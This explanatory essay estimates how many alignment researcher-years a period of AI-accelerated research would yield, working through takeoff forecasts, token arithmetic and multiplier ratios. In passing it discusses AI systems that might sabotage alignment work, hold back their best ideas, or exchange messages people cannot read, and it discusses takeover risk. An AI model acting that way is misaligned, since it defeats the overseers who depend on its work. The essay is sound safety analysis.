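# Converting months of AI speed-up into alignment researcher-years

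## What takeoff models give and what has to be converted

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. For most of its history people have done this work, so anyone could estimate a year's output by counting the researchers. That method stops working once AI systems do a large part of AI research. A developer can run thousands of copies of one system, and each copy may finish a task many times faster than a person would. A few months of such work might equal years of work by the human staff, and some writers on AI safety hope to use such a period to solve alignment problems that people alone would not solve in time.

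Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how much alignment research would get done in the period. This period, called the window, is the time when AI systems substantially speed up alignment research but developers can still use them without an unacceptable risk of takeover (the systems seizing control from people). Writers usually measure the research in researcher-years, each equal to one human researcher's work in a year without AI help. Estimates vary widely. Lukas Finnveden calculates that a few months would provide thousands of researcher-years, while other writers expect little of the extra labor to produce alignment results.

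The raw figures come from takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI systems contribute to AI research. These models cover capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more able or cheaper to run. Anyone estimating the amount of alignment research has to derive it from speeds and dates that forecasters calculated for capabilities research.

### The AI 2027 forecast

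AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the scenario's pace through four milestones. It bases all its dates on the assumptions that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow afterwards.

| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Median date | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only (median) |
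|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best coder, faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
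| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The progress multiplier is the factor by which research results arrive faster with AI, after accounting for limits such as computing power. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a multiplier of 5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in five weeks without AI.

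To get the dates, the authors estimate how long human researchers alone would need to cross each gap on fixed hardware. A simulation then calculates how long that work takes at a multiplier that rises from one milestone's value to the next. Four years of human work, done at a multiplier rising from 5 to 25, take a median of 0.3 calendar years. The next gap holds 19 years of human work but also takes a median of 0.3 years, because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The last column of the table therefore already converts takeoff months into years of unaided human work, but only for capabilities research. The forecast has no such column for alignment.

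The authors acknowledge that these numbers rest largely on judgment. Their 80 percent interval for how long humans alone would take to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one runs from 2.3 to 380 years. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described the takeoff forecast mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning, though it did inform the spacing of the milestones in the story.

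AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 31, 2025) has since replaced the old model. It renames the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and gives a slower median takeoff, with a 38 percent probability of one at least as fast as the old median. Much of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at research taste, meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste were improving. An August 2026 update slows takeoff somewhat further, because the model now includes the training run needed before a software improvement yields a better system. The update also states explicitly that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is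 technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The 2025 table is therefore out of date as a forecast, but it is still useful for showing how the quantities fit together, because it gives each milestone one definition and one multiplier.

### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a period of rapid AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, without additional chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, models one starting on the day a company fully automates its AI research. Here, "fully automates" means that the company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies cognitive labor by 30 × 30 = 900.

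From that day the simulation follows a loop in which better software supplies more AI labor and more AI labor produces better software, while compute stays constant. Four uncertain quantities drive it:

- the initial speed-up of software progress, between 2 and 32 with a median of 8;
- the returns to research, meaning how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles (median 1.2, and progress accelerates only above 1);
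- the distance to the limits of software, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates;
- the loss from adding researchers in parallel.

The results are probabilities that several years of AI progress will be compressed into a much shorter period. Forethought puts the chance that at least three years of progress fit into one year or less at about 60 percent, and the chance that they fit into four months at about 40 percent. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20 percent for one year or less and about 10 percent for four months.

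Reading a multiplier directly from these results can be misleading, because Forethought counts years of total AI progress at recent rates and assumes that half of that progress came from growing compute. Only software improves during the simulated explosion, so "three years in one" means six years of software progress in one year. The average multiplier for that year is therefore roughly 6 on the scale of the AI 2027 table, which also covers only software.

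Forethought chose a cautious median of 8 for the initial speed-up. In an earlier survey, five researchers from AI companies gave direct estimates that correspond to about 10 for software. Multiplying their estimates for separate sources of speed-up gives 28, and a simple economic equation gives 15. Forethought went lower partly because weaker AI systems will have found the easy improvements before full automation arrives. The 8 is best compared with the speed-up of 5 for AI 2027's superhuman coder, because that forecast's superhuman AI researcher matches the company's best scientist, while Forethought's copies match the people they replace. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses to understand new developments or to make sure that the work is safe.

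### Labor multiplier and progress multiplier

In Forethought's model, the same event is a factor of 900 in labor and a factor of 8 in progress, so a conversion has to state which one it uses. The labor multiplier is how many times faster human researchers would have to work, without AI, to match the research labor available with AI. The progress multiplier is usually smaller because research also needs compute for experiments, and working faster doesn't give researchers more of it.

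Kwa (2026) works through a small example. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard production function, the researcher's total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83, which is the labor multiplier. To convert this into a progress multiplier, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises labor to the power 0.55 and gives the remaining weight to compute. With compute unchanged, the progress multiplier is 1.77. Doubling the rate of progress would take a labor multiplier of about 3.5. Kwa presents the assumptions as his own, notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and warns that AI-written code may be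 wordier or less useful than the old code, so the example is better for illustrating the arithmetic than for estimating Anthropic's actual speed-up.

The gap between the labor multiplier and the progress multiplier grows with the amount of labor. In Forethought's equation, the number of parallel copies is raised to the power 0.6, because many workers at once achieve less than their number suggests. With this parallel penalty, thirty copies are worth 30^0.6, or about 7.7, workers. The penalty does not apply to serial speed, which is how much faster than a human a single copy works through a chain of dependent steps. For full automation, with each copy working 30 times as fast as a human, the labor multiplier is 7.7 × 30, or about 230. Labor and compute have equal weight in the equation, so progress speeds up by a factor of √230, or about 15.

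Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at 25 for their superhuman AI researcher by a different path, though they too start from 30 times the number of workers at 30 times the speed:

1. A researcher who works 30 times faster has one thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. From informal polls the authors guess that a tenfold cut in compute would slow a researcher to 40 percent of the normal pace, and they extrapolate to 22 percent for a thirtyfold cut. Thirty times 0.22 is about 7.
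2. Thirty times as many workers add a factor of 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6.
3. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5, which the authors derive from eight answers by friends who work or worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
4. Copies of one system share their blind spots, which takes away between 5 and 75 percent.

The product is 26, with a 90 percent interval of 8 to 139. A separate list of possible speed-ups gave 417, which the authors set aside because it felt too high. Both estimates in the twenties rely on a handful of opinions, but like Forethought's equation, they give a progress multiplier in the tens for a 900-fold increase in labor.

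Labor may count for even less. In the model from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks, ten times as much human labor goes into each remaining one. Under Kwa's assumed range for the weight of labor, this multiplies research output by only about 1.2 to 2.2 at constant compute. Forethought's median exponents give a factor of 2.0 for a tenfold increase in parallel labor, near the top of that range.

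### Two routes to researcher-years

The top-down route begins with people:

researcher-years = human staff × labor multiplier × duration in years

Ten alignment researchers with a labor multiplier of 20 produce 100 researcher-years in six months. If the multiplier rises during that period, researcher-years have to be calculated for each month and then added up. Some writers use the progress multiplier instead of the labor multiplier. The product then measures research results by the human time they would have taken, and it applies to alignment every compute limit that the takeoff model assumes for capabilities research.

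Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier applies to the workforce that a company would have had if hiring had followed its old trend without automation. They warn against applying it to the company's current employees. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people, with no change in its AI systems.

The bottom-up route begins with machines:

researcher-years = copies × serial speed × duration in years × quality relative to a human × share assigned to alignment

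AI 2027 supplies most of the inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that in 2027 OpenBrain will own computing power equal to 10 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and could use 5 percent of it to run 200,000 copies of its automated researcher. They treat these copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best humans, because one agent may need several copies, for instance to try a problem several ways and keep the best attempt. At a quality of 1, meaning no better than a human, the 50,000 agents supply 1.5 million researcher-years per calendar year. Multiplying all 200,000 copies by 30 would overstate this fourfold.

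Two other inputs, working hours and the date, are just as easy to misjudge. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI systems do not sleep, so a system that is 30 times faster per working hour is arguably 60 or 100 times faster per week, but they choose not to raise their multiplier to account for this. The date matters even more. Forethought sketches a case in which six years' worth of progress turns 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed into 30 million at 120 times. A month at the end would contain 4,000 times as much labor as a month at the start, without counting any improvement in quality.

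Each route gives the total labor on its own, so combining them counts the same labor twice. The labor multiplier already includes the number of copies and their speed. Suppose 30 copies, each running at 30 times human speed, replace one researcher. If each copy is as good as that researcher, they can supply at most 900 researcher-years in a year. Multiplying the 30 copies by the labor multiplier of 230 gives 6,900, more than seven times the work the copies can do.

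Even without that mistake, the routes give very different totals. The table shows several ways to count one year of work by the 30 copies in Forethought's definition.

| Way of counting | Researcher-years per replaced researcher per year |
|---|---|
| Copies × serial speed | 900 |
| Labor multiplier, after the parallel penalty | about 230 |
| Progress multiplier from the same equation | about 15 |
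| Progress multiplier that Forethought uses as its median | 8 |

The highest and lowest rows describe the same machines but differ by a factor of more than 100. The highest, 900, counts hours of work and ignores diminishing returns from adding copies. The lowest, 8, counts results in a field where experiments compete for chips. The right figure for alignment research depends on how much diminishing returns and competition for chips reduce that field's output, which takeoff models don't estimate.

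The two calculations can also give different results because of the share of labor that goes to alignment. In the top-down calculation, that share is fixed by the number of alignment researchers a company employs, or would employ on trend. In the bottom-up calculation, the company sets the share by allocating computing power, and can change it within a day. If 1 percent of the human staff works on alignment but the company assigns 20 percent of its AI labor to it, that difference alone makes the bottom-up total 20 times higher.

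### The present size of the field

For comparison, a count of organizations in the field, updated in 2025, gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and about 500 in non-technical work such as governance, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figure of 600 is too high for alignment research alone, which is a narrower category than technical safety research. But the count also misses organizations its compiler couldn't find and people who spend only part of their time on safety. The field produces on the order of several hundred researcher-years per year.

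If 1 percent of OpenBrain's projected workforce did alignment research, it would match a year of the whole field's work in about two weeks to 17 months, depending on the counting method. OpenBrain's 50,000 agents are about 30 times the human research staff that Kokotajlo and Lifland project for 2027, which implies about 1,700 people. Counted bottom-up, 1 percent is 500 agents, who need about two weeks at 30 times human speed. Counted top-down, 1 percent is 17 people, who need about eight weeks with a labor multiplier of 230 and about 17 months with the progress multiplier of 25.

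## The case that a few months hold thousands of researcher-years

People who count AI research labor simply as copies times speed expect a great many copies because training a language model takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just finished a training run therefore already has enough chips to run an enormous number of copies of the new model. If those copies can do useful alignment research, and the developer can stop building stronger systems for a few months, the copies would probably do more research in that time than the field has done in its whole history.

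Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quantified this argument in May 2023. His scenario has several companies or countries racing toward superintelligence, with a cautious group holding a small lead. He presented his figures as one end of a wide range of possibilities.

### What a training cluster can run

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average somewhat less than a word. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), Finnveden works out how many tokens a developer could generate on the chips it used for training. He starts from an estimate that the world's graphics processors and TPUs (Google's AI chips) could together perform about 4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations per second in early 2023. He supposes that the developer trains a single model for a year on a quarter of that capacity, or 10^21 operations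 per second.

1. By a rule of thumb from 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with p parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) should train on 20p tokens. Generating one token takes 4p operations, a figure that allows for chips standing idle half the time. Training on one token takes three times as many, or 12p.
2. The whole training run therefore takes 12p × 20p = 240p² operations. A year at 10^21 per second supplies 3 × 10^28, which is enough for a model with about 11 trillion parameters.
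3. Generating one token with that model takes about 4.4 × 10^13 operations. The training chips can therefore produce about 23 million tokens per second.

One line of the derivation gives 16 trillion parameters instead of 11 trillion, but the error doesn't affect the result, because the 23 million figure follows only from 11 trillion. A shorter calculation gives nearly the same answer. The model trains on about 220 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so in another year the chips could generate 660 trillion tokens, or roughly 22 million per second.

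Larger training runs allow more copies, because under the Chinchilla rule a larger model also needs more training data. For runs of equal length, tokens per second grow with the square root of training compute.

Finnveden guesses that each stream of text would run at about 50 tokens per second. Large models at the time ran at 30 to 40. Bigger models would be slower, while better hardware and techniques would increase speed, and he says he is quite unsure which effect would be larger. At 50 tokens per second, the cluster could run 460,000 streams at once, which he rounds to 500,000.

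A window might exist because far fewer than 23 million people do AI research, so AI systems would overtake human researchers in total output while each token was still worth much less than a second of human thought. Finnveden expects such systems to get their results by thinking at great length, dividing tasks into small pieces, and generating many candidate solutions and keeping the best. People can follow small steps more easily than large leaps, so he expects these systems to be easier to supervise and align than one stronger system with the same output. They could also become productive before any one of them is capable enough to be dangerous.

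He sees two ways this could fail. Developers might train groups of AI systems together until the systems exchange messages that people cannot read. AI might also take over research one task at a time, with each system already far better than people at its own task, so large numbers of mediocre AI researchers would never appear.

### From tokens to researcher-years

To turn tokens into alignment research, Finnveden imagines a cautious group of developers some months ahead of its competitors. The group keeps its lead if none of its technology leaks and it advances as fast as the others will when they reach the same point. Once further progress would bring a significant risk of takeover, the group stops all capabilities research and uses its AI systems for alignment research for as long as its lead lasts.

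He assumes that 100 tokens, ten from each of ten parallel streams, contribute as much to alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. He therefore counts ten streams as one AI researcher. At 50 tokens per second per stream, an AI researcher produces 500 tokens per second, equivalent to five seconds of human work. Machines also run 24 hours a day while people work about 8, which triples the figure, so each AI researcher completes 15 months of human work in a calendar month.

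Finnveden reports that every month of lead corresponds to 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. But his inputs give about three times as many researchers, because 23 million tokens per second divided by 500 is 46,000.

| | Published | Recalculated from the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in parallel | 15,000 | 46,000 |
| Months of human work each completes per calendar month | 15 | 15 |
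| Researcher-years per month of lead | 18,750 | 57,500 |

The difference comes from how working hours are counted. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, 23 million tokens per second are worth 230,000 seconds of human research every second. Finnveden appears to divide 230,000 by 15 to get 15,000 researchers. But the 15 includes a factor of three for machines working through the night, and the 230,000 does not, so the total leaves out that factor. The right divisor is 5, the speed-up per hour of running time.

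Counting in seconds confirms the larger figure. In a 30-day month, the cluster does about 6 × 10^11 seconds of human research. A person working 8 hours a day for those 30 days works 864,000 seconds. Dividing the first number by the second gives 690,000 researcher-months, or 57,500 researcher-years. Finnveden's footnote contains the same 6 × 10^11 but labels it as tokens per second, which may have caused the error. Both calculations assume that people work every day of the month. With an ordinary working year of 2,000 hours, the corrected total would rise to about 83,000 researcher-years.

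The correction strengthens the case. Technical AI safety research employs about 600 full-time equivalents, so one month of lead would match 31 years of their combined work by the published figure and 96 years by the recalculated one.

Finnveden also sketches a larger case, in which the developer uses 1,000 times as much computing power for training and finishes in 4 months instead of 12. The square-root rule gives a factor of about 32 and the shorter run another factor of 3, so the chips can run about 100 times as many copies. His result is 1.5 million researchers working for 15 months, or 1.9 million researcher-years per month of lead, which the correction raises to about 5.8 million. The cluster would have to be 3,000 times as fast as the one in the basic case, or 750 times the world's entire stock of chips in early 2023, so the larger case is best read as an illustration of how the result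 grows with hardware.

A paused developer could also keep making its existing AI models cheaper to run without making them more capable. Finnveden mentions a separate model in which these efficiency gains multiply the research hours by 10 to 1,000.

### The exchange rate between tokens and research

Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens per researcher-second. The total is inversely proportional to that figure, so a tenfold error in it would matter more than the arithmetic slip.

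| Tokens that equal one second of human research | Months of work per AI researcher per calendar month | Researcher-years per month of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 575,000 |
| 100 | 15 | 57,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 5,750 |

The table keeps ten streams per AI researcher, so every row has 46,000 researchers and only their speed changes. At 1,000 tokens, each researcher thinks at half human speed and outproduces a person only by working longer hours. A developer could instead split each researcher's work among a hundred streams and have 4,600 researchers who each complete 15 months of work per month. The total output would be the same, but the arrangement would suit different problems.

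Even the pessimistic row gives thousands of researcher-years per month. If a second of human research took almost 10,000 tokens, Finnveden's cluster would still match a year of the field's technical work in one month.

Later data make Finnveden's guess of 100 tokens per second of human work look reasonable for some kinds of work. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, looked at the software tasks that METR uses to compare AI systems with people. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. That is 28 to 278 tokens per second of human work, a range that includes his guess. At his 23 million tokens per second, this range would give between about 21,000 and 207,000 researcher-years per month.

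The comparison covers only tasks that the model can do. It does not show how many tokens equal a given amount of researcher time spent choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing, and extra tokens will not help a system that cannot do those things at all. Finnveden similarly warns that a fixed number of tokens per researcher-second is unrealistic, because AI systems will have a very different mix of talents from people.

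The number of researcher-years gained per month also depends on when the developer pauses. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Finnveden's cluster would match 10,000 people if the AI systems needed about 7,000 tokens to do one second of human work. A developer that paused at that point would get some 830 researcher-years per month, which is more than the safety field produces in a year but far below the headline figure. To need only 100 tokens, the systems would have to be 70 times as productive per token. The large totals therefore require AI systems that can do far more work than the human workforce and that a cautious developer can still use safely.

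### Finnveden's other caveats

Finnveden names several further conditions, and most of them concern the length of the window or the right to use it.

- If someone steals the leader's models, the whole lead disappears at once. The leader's main effect on the world would then have been to help less cautious developers build superintelligence sooner.
- Training runs are expensive, and a developer may have to sell access to its models to pay for them. Wide use tends to leak information about how the models work.
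- A system may be safe without anyone being able to establish that it is. A cautious developer can use only the systems it has good reason to trust, and these may be less productive.
- Stopping capabilities research at the decisive moment is a very large commitment. The developer would need agreement inside the organization, promises made in advance, or pressure from regulators.
- A well-meaning organization could still misjudge the risks or implement its safeguards badly.

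He also notes that human supervisors could hold the work back if the safety methods depend on them.

Preparation also affects the result, because the amount of work a developer can safely hand over depends on how much alignment research people have already done and whether they have broken the remaining problems into well-defined pieces that weaker systems can handle. Finnveden's estimate is therefore not a reason to postpone alignment research until the window opens. He says several times that relying on a large speed-up under a short deadline is frightening and that a collective slowdown would be much safer.

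### Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a far larger estimate in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 a leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers day and night.

The calculation uses prices to estimate how many tokens AI chips can generate. In 2024 a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Aschenbrenner assumes that the price per token of the best models will stay about the same. He values an hour on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, at one dollar. Tens of millions of these chips (30 million fits his result) would then generate about a trillion tokens per hour. He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 per hour, so the chips would match the thinking of about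 167 million people. He rounds this up to 200 million, then halves it to 100 million to leave chips free for experiments.

Aschenbrenner's chips produce only about 12 times as many tokens as Finnveden's cluster, 280 million per second against 23 million. The exchange rate between tokens and researchers accounts for much more of the gap between the two estimates. Aschenbrenner equates one researcher with 100 tokens per minute, or 1.7 per second, so he values each token 60 times as highly as Finnveden does. At Finnveden's rate, his 100 million researchers would be about 1.4 million.

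The next table applies different exchange rates to the same 23 million tokens per second.

| Basis for the exchange rate | Tokens per second of human work | Researcher-years per month |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's guess at the speed of an inner monologue | 1.7 | about 3.5 million |
| Human thinking at 380 words per minute, from Epoch AI | 8 | about 690,000 |
| Finnveden's guess | 100 | 57,500 |
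| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, upper end of its token use | 278 | about 21,000 |

The first two rows are based on how quickly people form words in their heads. They give the right conversion rate only if a model needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work, and GPT-5 used many more on METR's tasks. Finnveden's rate allows for longer and less efficient reasoning, so it is the better starting point for systems not yet as good as people.

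Aschenbrenner also expects the copies to run faster if the company runs fewer of them. He uses a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, by which a developer can replace k³ copies with one copy that works k² times as fast, lowering total output by a factor of k. With k at about 5, he exchanges 100 million copies at 5 times human speed for about 1 million at 100 times. He seems to count speed twice. The 100 million is already the chips' total output, which at 5 times human speed comes from 20 million copies. The same trade would leave about 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed.

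He also argues that the copies would have advantages beyond their number. Developers would have to train only one automated researcher and could then copy it, whereas 100 million new employees would each need training. Every copy could have read the whole literature on machine learning and could learn from what the others found. If he is right, a count of human equivalents understates what the copies can do.

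Two of Aschenbrenner's other expectations are less favorable to the case for a large conversion. He expects a million times more research effort to speed up capabilities research, the subject he writes about, by only about tenfold, because computing power for experiments is limited. He calls that figure conservative. He also expects AI abilities to be uneven, so that by the time a system can do every part of a researcher's job, it will be far better than people at some parts, such as coding. Developers would then have to align partly superhuman systems before they could use even the first fully automated researchers. That would remove much of the safety margin in Finnveden's argument, which depends on systems that are individually weaker than people.

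### What newer compute estimates change

Finnveden's hardware figures date from early 2023 and Aschenbrenner's from 2024, and companies have since installed many more chips. Finnveden described his hypothetical cluster as a quarter of the world's supply of computing power. It equals about 1 million H100s, each of which performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 at the end of 2023.

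Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. A quarter of that, 5 million, is close to what Google owned, although Google DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's chips. Under the square-root rule, a year of training on 5 million H100s would allow about 51 million tokens per second. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, that is roughly 129,000 researcher-years per month. Finnveden's estimate of world supply is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because it included many graphics processors that could hardly have run a large model.

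Model size has affected token output more than the number of chips has. Finnveden's model would use all of its 11 trillion parameters for every token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion, so each token takes far less compute. It also estimates that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens per day in autumn 2025, or 220 million per second. That is nearly ten times Finnveden's figure, from fewer than half as many chips.

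Google's numbers are of the same order. The company reported in its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that customers' direct use of its models exceeded 16 billion tokens per minute, or about 270 million per second, up from 10 billion per minute a quarter earlier. It had previously announced a total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens per month across all its products, or about 500 million per second. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objects that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and reveal little about practical value.

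The objection applies to the whole method. Google's total exceeds the trillion tokens per hour that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027, and OpenAI came close to it in 2025. By his exchange rate, OpenAI's tokens would have equaled the continuous work of about 130 million people. Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that the models can already do. The supply of tokens has turned out roughly as large as these writers expected or larger. Their estimates now depend on how much alignment research a token can produce, and adding chips does not answer that question.

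Most of these tokens go to paying customers, so a developer that diverted all of them to alignment would also lose revenue. Finnveden's worry about financing therefore applies to the chips that make the newer totals so large.

Falling costs, by contrast, let the same budget buy more work. In a September 2026 report under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman find that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Their figure holds performance fixed, so it fits a developer that has paused at a certain level of capability better than Aschenbrenner's constant price, which applies to the best model of the day. If costs kept falling at that rate, the same budget would buy almost twice as much work at the end of a three-month window as at its start, and Finnveden's tenfold gain would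 take most of a year. A paused developer might not keep up this pace, because cheaper performance often comes from training new models.

### Why more labor of the same kind should help

A large number of researcher-years is useful only if more research can solve alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that AI labor would be enough wherever human labor would have been. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build what he calls an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), meaning AI systems that safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

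His argument runs as follows:

1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. If people could manage the superintelligence on their own, they could therefore also manage the MVP.
3. With the MVP they would have more research labor of at least equal quality, so they could still do whatever they could have done without it, and probably sooner.

If the human route works, the automated route works too. The automated route could also work where the human route fails, since people might be able to build the MVP but need its help for everything after that. Carlsmith points out that forecasters already think about capabilities research this way. They usually expect automated researchers to take over partway, rather than people building superintelligence by hand.

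The argument and Finnveden's numbers together give a rough estimate of how long alignment would take. Suppose people would need 60,000 researcher-years to solve it, which is a century of work for the present technical field. AI systems would need about a month at 57,500 researcher-years per month, or between ten and eleven months if matching one second of human research takes 1,000 tokens. Nobody knows how much research alignment will take, and these estimates also assume that 60,000 researcher-years compressed into a few months achieve as much as 60,000 spread over a century. Carlsmith's claim that the automated route is possible does not depend on that assumption, but any claim that it would be quick does.

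Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect suitable AI systems to exist in time. A system able to take control from people could probably do alignment research as well as top experts, and it would eventually have to solve a version of the alignment problem to make sure its successors shared its goals. Someone will therefore probably have systems with the necessary ability for at least some time before a takeover. The difficulty is getting them to use that ability safely. A system might sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas. Even a system without such aims might do poorly, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good research and few experts who can give feedback during training.

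The argument fails if no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously and says developers would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or look for better researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. The argument also fails in practice if the developer has an MVP but too little time, or assigns too few chips, staff and money to the work. He considers these practical failures extremely serious and offers no remedy except making the time and doing the work. If a developer with Finnveden's cluster assigned 1 percent of its AI labor to alignment, it would get 575 researcher-years per month instead of 57,500.

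## The case for a smaller multiplier in alignment research

Finnveden's totals assume that a developer stops building stronger systems and puts its AI labor into alignment. If the developer keeps building them, the AI systems that speed up its alignment research also speed up its capabilities research, so each stronger system arrives sooner and alignment researchers have fewer months to prepare for it. Whether AI helps them on balance depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. Some forecasters expect capabilities research to gain more, mainly because it is easier to check whether a new method makes a system more capable than whether it makes the system more trustworthy.

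### Why the ratio of the two multipliers matters

Suppose capabilities research, without help from AI, would need C years to get from one level of AI to a more dangerous one. With a progress multiplier of m, it needs C/m years. If alignment research has a progress multiplier of a, it makes a × C/m years of progress in that time, measured at the pace people would manage without AI. When a equals m, alignment research makes C years of progress.

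If AI speeds up capabilities and alignment research equally, alignment ends up no further behind capabilities than it would have been without AI. Supporters of automated alignment research can use this to answer people who fear that takeoff will leave no time: if ten years of capabilities progress happen in eight months, so do ten years of alignment progress. But someone who thinks alignment needs 20 years of work by the end of that capabilities progress will still expect it to fall ten years short.

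If alignment research has the smaller multiplier, it falls behind capabilities research, and the gap grows as capabilities research speeds up. A simple model sets alignment's multiplier to m^b, with b below 1, so alignment research gains C × m^(b−1) years. Ryan Greenblatt has used an exponent of 0.6, which gives C × m^−0.4. The table applies this formula to ten years of capabilities progress.

| Capabilities multiplier | Calendar time for ten years of capabilities progress | Alignment multiplier with exponent 0.6 | Alignment progress in that time |
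|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 months | 1.9 | 6.4 years |
| 15 | 8 months | 5.1 | 3.4 years |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 15.8 | 1.6 years |

In the bottom row, alignment research runs almost 16 times as fast as people could do it, but less of it gets done before the more dangerous systems arrive than in any other row.

If a developer pauses, the order of the rows reverses. Capabilities research has stopped, so only the length of the pause limits the work, and a higher alignment multiplier is better. With the same exponent, a three-month pause gives about 6 months of alignment progress when the capabilities multiplier has reached 3, 15 months when it has reached 15, and four years when it has reached 100. A smaller alignment multiplier would therefore reduce Finnveden's totals, but he could still expect more alignment progress from a later pause than from an earlier one.

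The estimate also depends on whether C is measured in years of total AI progress or years of software progress. In Forethought's simulation, where only software improves, C years of total AI progress require 2C years of software progress. If the alignment multiplier equals the software multiplier, alignment then gains 2C years of research. With the exponent of 0.6, it would still gain at least C years until the software multiplier passed about 5.7. Taking C from a forecast of total AI progress and m from a forecast of software progress will therefore understate the alignment research by half.

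### Greenblatt's estimate

The exponent of 0.6 appears in an alignment roadmap that accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. One commenter reads it as a plan to slow AI research just enough for alignment research to outpace it, which would make the ratio of the two speeds most important to the plan.

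The roadmap presents the ideas of Greenblatt and a co-author, who call it a very rough draft and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes. It estimates that safety research, a wider field than alignment, speeds up by a factor of about 3 on average in the period leading up to the superhuman coder. That period begins when AI systems triple the labor available for AI research. The roadmap uses a factor of 15 for the superhuman coder itself. The estimate of 3 is probably Greenblatt's rather than his co-author's.

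In one version, he assumes that the speed-up of safety research equals the speed-up of AI research raised to the power 0.6. This gives a speed-up of safety research of 1.9 at the start of the period and 5.1 at the end. If the speed-up of AI research grows by a steady percentage each month, it averages 7.5 over the period, while the speed-up of safety research averages 3.3, close to the stated 3. The roadmap does not derive the exponent from data.

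According to the roadmap, AI should multiply labor less in safety research than in capabilities research, because safety researchers are more confused about their problems and their results are harder to verify. Better elicitation (getting a system to use the abilities it has) could close part of the gap. Safety research also probably gains more from extra labor, relative to extra compute, than capabilities research does. Greenblatt expects safety research to lag slightly further behind after the superhuman coder, because developers will find it hard to elicit good work from their systems and will have to restrict them to prevent sabotage, but he is very uncertain about that period.

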